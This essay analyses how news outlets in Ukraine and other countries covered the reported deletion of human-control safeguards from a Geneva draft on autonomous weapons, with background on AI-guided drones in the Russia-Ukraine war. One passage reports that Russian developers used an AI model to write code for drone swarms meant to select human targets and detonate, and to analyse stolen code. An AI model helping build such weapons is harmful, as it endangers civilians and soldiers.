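The war plausibly shaped how Kyiv's newsrooms reported the Geneva deletions, since Ukrainians live under attack from drones that partly steer themselves. Its influence is hard to test, though, because the war gave editors reasons both to criticise the deletions and to accept them. One editor might condemn Russia for loosening rules on weapons that it fires at Ukrainian cities. Another might think that looser rules suit a country whose own engineers are building such weapons. If both angry and relaxed articles count as signs of the war's influence, no article could be evidence against that influence.

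### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a sentence about the front that was not in the Post report, because someone in the newsroom had to decide to add it. What each writer kept or dropped from the report is also evidence, since all the September articles started from that text, but haste and lack of space affect those choices as much as conviction does.

Where an outlet placed the story and which other stories it linked to are weaker evidence of the war's influence. A site with a military section will put a weapons story there whether or not its country is at war, and software or a hurried editor may have chosen the links.

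None of this means much without a comparison with outlets in other countries. If an Indian agency stressed the same deletion as a Ukrainian one, the war in Ukraine can't be the reason. But the outlets available for comparison are not all neutral. Israel has used AI in its own wars, and Russia is both Ukraine's enemy and one of the two states accused of the deletions. IANS in India and Xinhua in China are the clearest outsiders. The Polish sites fall in between, since Poland borders Ukraine but isn't fighting in the war.

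### What AI does in the drones

Most of the AI in the war's drones does less than the September headlines suggest. Two days before the Post report, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that both armies had fielded drones that use AI to navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves to them. She called these drones semi-autonomous and said that fully autonomous ones did not yet dominate the battlefield.

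*A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), in which the independent Russian outlet Meduza summarises a New York Times investigation, explains more clearly what the pilot and the machine each do. Until this summer, the armies had used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack. In those drones, a human operator chooses the target and the drone then locks onto it automatically.

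The Times investigated an attack that seems to have gone further. On 6 July, Russian drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drones had flown without operators, for reasons that Meduza lists:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted a radio signal.
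- Inside the drones were small Nvidia computers holding images of the terrain, which a drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

The investigators could read all this because it was unencrypted, which the Ukrainian site Euromaidan Press mentioned in its headline (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can find it on resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

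The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody steered the drones at the end, but it is less certain what the machine itself selected. The investigators work for one side in the war. They showed the Times's reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the drone that killed the three people.

According to Meduza, the investigators also believe that an operator programs the drone before launch to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where the drone picks something it recognises, such as propane tanks. This makes the attack hard to classify under the Geneva draft. The chair of the expert group had explained that a weapon is not autonomous if the planners choose a particular target, and here they may have chosen the petrol station. The best-known "fully autonomous" attack of 2026 could therefore fall outside the draft rules.

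By one account, Ukraine had done something similar two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told the magazine New Scientist about ten quadcopters that flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to a pilot. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later sent other drones to look and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, describes his statements in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) as the only evidence that such weapons have killed soldiers. He is a single source describing his own industry's product, and the drones had no video link to record the attack.

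Russia and Ukraine are both still testing autonomous weapons. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. No deaths from the Crimean tests had come to light by late August. McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating within a few years, and worries that battlefield incentives will displace human decisions about proportionate force and civilian safety.

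### What Ukrainian officials say about autonomy

Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media. As written, this rule is close to the safeguard that UNN reported as lost in Geneva. But the same article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, and Fedorov's account of the Crimean tests is hard to reconcile with a strict ban. The ministry may treat tests as an exception, or the rule may apply mainly to the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russian drones.

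Ukraine's diplomats have supported general rules. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that Ukraine was one of only 35 of the 85 states attending a 2026 summit to sign a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. In Geneva, its delegate defended predictability and reliability but called human judgment and control "not absolute". Officially, Ukraine wants weapons that do what their users expect, but it has avoided promising that a person will approve every strike.

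Some experts doubt that such a promise would be worth much. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument". He said operators are under constant pressure to defer to a machine that is faster and seems more authoritative. An operator who rightly agrees with the machine pleases everybody, he argued, but one who rightly disagrees changes nothing. He also said that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, instead asked for clearer rules, partly because people use the word "autonomous" loosely.

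This argument had appeared in Ukraine's English-language press five weeks before the Post report. Ukrainian writers could have given the deletions a local angle by citing the defence ministry's rule, Fedorov's tests or the Geneva delegate's speech. Neither Kaduk nor Litvinova mentioned any of them, and they don't appear in UNN's headline or summary.

### Attacked with such weapons, and building them

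Ukraine is attacked with autonomous weapons and also develops them. Of the September articles, only Litvinova's in Glavcom conveys both. She wrote that both sides in the war rely increasingly on autonomous systems, and the links below her text included one about the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

Focus readers saw only Russia's side of it, and only if they clicked on the article by Chumachenko linked at the end. That article draws on a report by the AI company Anthropic about misuse of its Claude models. Much of the article is about espionage. Russian hackers broke into the mail servers of companies that supply drone components, stole a software kit for a computer-vision system, and used AI to work through its code and hardware specifications within days.

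He then describes a group called DronDoc or Serafim, which he links to the Russian Academy of Sciences and to defence ministry money. The group used Claude to write software for a swarm of small attack drones, including the drones' coordination logic and the low-level code for their circuit boards. The developers meant the swarm to strike without a human deciding, with an onboard network that would identify a person as a target and send the command to detonate.

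This makes the link more relevant than its position suggests. A weapon that picks out a person and blows itself up is the kind the Geneva draft was about, and Russian developers were working on one while Russian diplomats were cutting the draft. But Chumachenko describes a project and doesn't indicate that Russia has used the swarm in combat. Kaduk didn't draw the connection, and the line introducing the link mentions Russia's use of AI in war in general but not autonomous weapons.

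In *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, a lead story for the Kyiv newsletter The Counteroffensive, Poda (2026) also used an Anthropic report to describe Russian espionage and weapons work. Her editors added that the AI tools that save their newsroom hours do the same for Russian drone developers.

Ukrainian outlets have reported openly on their own side's weapons. In June, when New Scientist published Kokhanovskyy's claim, the site Glavnoe v Ukraini said in its headline that Ukrainian AI drones had "eliminated occupiers" by themselves for the first time, but in its summary it said only that the drones "may have" killed people (Shpodareva (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв'язку*, "Without an operator or a connection"). Five days later, InternetUA also presented the event as a Ukrainian first in its headline (Sizov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*),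 though Sizov added that the technology was not widely used and was still debated.

InternetUA later accused the US and Russia of "sabotaging" a convention on such weapons. This probably isn't hypocrisy, because the site takes much of its copy from elsewhere and probably has no consistent editorial position on autonomous weapons. It checks that copy so little that the June article calls the town of Chasiv Yar "Hodyn Yar", apparently because translation software read the Russian form of the name as the word for "hours".

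Embarrassment over their own army's autonomous drones is unlikely to be why Ukrainian newsrooms didn't mention the war in September, since their June articles had advertised those drones. In October, Kuzakov (2026) described both armies as using AI in drones, missiles and command systems. His article for Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, was titled *«Добре, що є штучний інтелект»* ("It's good that there is artificial intelligence").

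### The Ukrainian texts beside Indian, Israeli, Chinese and Russian ones

The outlets differed little in which deletions they reported. Focus, InternetUA, IANS, Ynet, Xinhua and Rossiyskaya Gazeta all listed the three that the Post reported, with minor omissions such as the word "reliable" in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's first article. IANS went beyond the Post by adding items from Human Rights Watch's list, including traceability, and by reporting that the text still requires human control and judgement. UNN named only the human check in its headline and summary.

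Quotations and wars vary more. The table covers the headline and summary for UNN, and the headline, summary and opening paragraphs for Ynet.

| Outlet | Whose views it carries | Wars it names |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Coyle | None |
| UNN | Nobody | None |
| Glavcom | Coyle, van Rooijen, Lennane, an unnamed source | Iran, Gaza, Ukraine |
| InternetUA | Coyle, an unnamed source | Iran, Gaza |
| IANS | Coyle and her organisation | Iran |
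| Ynet | Unnamed people in human rights groups | None |
| Xinhua | An unnamed expert | None |
| Rossiyskaya Gazeta, news item | Guterres | None |
| Rossiyskaya Gazeta, weapons section | Korotchenko and a member of a UN scientific panel | None |

If the drone war had driven the coverage, Ukrainian writers should have mentioned it more often than others did. Of the five Ukrainian texts, counting NV along with the outlets in the table, one names the war in Ukraine. Of the four from countries that are not fighting in it, again leaving out Ynet, Spider's Web names the war, while gram.pl, IANS and Xinhua don't. These numbers are too small to show that the rates are equal, since one more sentence in Focus would have doubled the Ukrainian share. But they don't support the idea that Ukrainian outlets made more of the war.

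The choice of which deletion to stress is even clearer evidence against the war as the explanation. UNN led with the deletion of the human check on targets, which a Ukrainian reader might well connect with drones overhead. But the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, which publishes in Russian, built its headline and one-sentence summary of 27 September around the same deletion. IANS put it in its first sentence, and Ynet in its summary. Editors in several countries could see that it was the most vivid item on the Post's list.

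Placement and linked stories don't set the Ukrainian outlets apart either. Focus ran the story in its military section, but so did Spider's Web, and the Chinese portal Sina tagged Tan's Xinhua report as international military affairs. One of the four links in Ynet's article is to a story about OpenAI protecting Ukraine from Russian cyberattacks, under a headline that begins "Joining the war". Judged by its links, an Israeli technology page connected Geneva with Ukraine about as firmly as Focus did. Ynet's tags include China, which has no part in the opening of the story, but not Russia.

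National interest does not easily explain some of the omissions abroad. Tan left out the American use of a chatbot in Iran, which a Chinese state agency might have wanted to report, though she kept the passage on the Pentagon's rules and their similarity to the deleted text. IANS kept the reference to Iran but replaced Gaza with "other recent conflicts". Both writers may have been saving space.

### Rossiyskaya Gazeta's second article

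The Russian government's newspaper differed most from the Post. Its first item, at 10:24 on 27 September, was a plain summary. At 14:55 its weapons section, "Russian Weapons", published a second article, in which Alexander Boiko repeated the three deletions and then gave readers reasons to doubt them.

He writes that it is hard to know how true the reports are because "fake news" has flooded the American media. As evidence, he cites President Trump's decision to withdraw accreditation from journalists at CNN, MSNBC and Politico after a quarrel over coverage of a summit. The Washington Post was not one of those outlets, and the quarrel was unrelated to Geneva.

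Boiko also suggests that the two teams of lawyers may have understood "ethical norms" differently, so perhaps nobody was rejecting human control in principle and the lawyers were only trying to agree on common terms for it. That fits the American delegate's description of his task as technical, but it fits Russia's position badly, because days after the session Russia's delegate told other states that each of them should decide its own forms and methods of control.

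Rossiyskaya Gazeta also quotes Igor Korotchenko, editor of the magazine National Defence, who thinks it is pointless to expect agreed limits on autonomous weapons while new armed conflicts keep breaking out. He doesn't mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Boiko mentions that Russia, China, Japan and the US are developing software to manage AI agents that choose targets, and links to an article on how Russia could "orchestrate" swarms of them. Focus's link presents Russian military AI as a threat, while Rossiyskaya Gazeta presents it as a capability.

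The war may have influenced this article, since the newspaper belongs to a government that uses such weapons. But state ownership explains the article's emphasis at least as well, because a state-owned newspaper has a motive to defend the government's diplomats in peacetime too.

### What research on news and on autonomous weapons suggests

Studies of wartime journalism suggest that the national differences should have been larger. *Journalism in the Crossfire* (2018), by Gunnar Nygren and colleagues, compared how Ukrainian, Russian, Polish and Swedish media covered the fighting in Ukraine in 2014, and found clear differences in framing, vocabulary and sources. That was coverage of the war itself, much of it by reporters with their own contacts. In September 2026 the newsrooms were rewriting a foreign newspaper's account of a closed meeting, and had little original material that could make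 their stories differ.

An older idea fits the Geneva coverage better. Michael Gurevitch, Mark Levy and Itzhak Roeh wrote in 1991 about how television stations "domesticate" foreign news by connecting it to stories their audiences already know. Litvinova did this for Glavcom's readers with the paragraph on the front. Gajewski did it in Spider's Web with chatbots, the race between AI companies and his Ukrainian example. Writers can domesticate news by connecting it to a familiar subject even when their own country isn't at war.

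Which side's weapons an outlet mentions may affect how readers judge autonomous weapons. In a survey experiment published in 2016, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop such weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups might do so. They were also much more willing to use them to protect American troops. If Ukrainians react similarly, a reader who follows Focus's link to Chumachenko could be less troubled by the lost safeguards than one who stops at Coyle's warning. Nobody has tested this on Focus's readers, and people under bombardment may react differently from Americans at peace.

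### Copying, diplomacy and competition for readers

Close copying explains what the outlets stressed better than the drone war does. They report the same deletions, blame the same two states and repeat Coyle's warning because the Post did. The November coverage also supports this, since UNIAN's text began to mention the war when its source changed from the Post to Reuters. Even then, the borrowed wording did not make clear who had done what. The UNIAN preview on InternetUA refers to the first use of fully autonomous systems "in Ukraine" without saying whose they were, and mind.ua's report lists Ukraine only as one of the conflicts where such weapons increase the risks.

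Litvinova's remark about both sides at the front and the link to Chumachenko are the best evidence that the war influenced the September articles, because the writers seem to have added them rather than copied them from the Post.

US-Russian diplomacy is a more speculative explanation. Ukrainians had good reason to watch for any sign of agreement between Washington and Moscow, because the two were discussing how the war might end. Headlines around UNN's November preview reported that China had confirmed a meeting of Trump, Putin and Xi for 19 November, and that the retired American general Keith Kellogg had outlined a ceasefire along the existing front line (UNN). Readers in Kyiv could easily have seen a warning in a story about the two powers acting together against everyone else.

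However, the pairing of the US and Russia came from the Post, and editors with no stake in Ukraine's borders emphasized it more than UNN or Focus did. Ynet called it a surprising alliance and illustrated the article with Putin and Trump. Most of the diplomacy UNN covered in late September also concerned other matters, such as Russia's rejection of a German appeal to stop escalating the war. By the time of the conference's result in November, Trump was speaking of a wider truce, so an editor preoccupied with a US-Russian deal had good reason to keep the two countries paired. UNN instead added Israel to its headline, as Reuters had to its report.

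Competition for readers explains the tone of the headlines better than diplomacy does. The most alarming headline came from the Russian site RuNews24, which on 1 October published *Началось! Роботам разрешили убивать людей* ("It has begun! Robots have been allowed to kill people"). The site added that the first law of robotics, a rule from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, had been repealed. Its introduction presented the story as a secret, claiming that the world's media had barely covered it, although news agencies and sites in at least half a dozen countries had already reported it.

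UNN's headline is mild by comparison, but it also had to compete for readers. On UNN's page of 27 September, an item about Sylvester Stallone's bulimia had slightly more views than the Geneva story, though the Stallone item had been up for several hours longer. Given that competition, a headline about machines deciding "whom to attack" makes sense even without a war.

This explanation also has exceptions. Xinhua and Rossiyskaya Gazeta's news desk wrote sober headlines, as one might expect of state outlets that depend less on clicks, but the headline on Boiko's article describes humanity as "defenceless" before AI. NV asks its readers for donations, yet it used the dry phrase "ethical safeguards".

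On balance, the drone war explains a few additions to the September coverage, mainly in Glavcom, and very little of what the outlets stressed. It may also have influenced the coverage in ways the articles don't show. For example, a Kyiv editor might have picked the story from Saturday night's news because of the drones, then seen no need to mention them to readers who already knew about them.

### What interviews or a larger sample could add

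Only the people who worked that night could settle this. Litvinova could explain why she added a mention of the front, and whoever attached Chumachenko's article to Kaduk's could say whether they searched for it or the site's software suggested it. If any of the writers knew that Ukraine's delegate had defended the deleted wording and left that out, the omission would be a stronger sign of editorial judgement than anything in the published texts.

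A different question is whether Ukrainian newsrooms habitually add the war to foreign stories, and a larger sample could answer it. A researcher could collect several dozen Ukrainian rewrites of foreign articles about AI, some about weapons and some about subjects such as copyright or jobs, and count how many mention the war when the original did not. The same count for Polish and Indian outlets would show whether the habit is particularly Ukrainian.

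The timing of battlefield news may also have affected what the outlets stressed. ZN.UA opened its Geneva report of 5 September with the Zaporizhzhia drone attack, less than two weeks after the Times had made it widely known, but left the attack out of the opening of its 27 September report. If other outlets did the same, recent battlefield news would explain their references to the fighting better than the war in general does.
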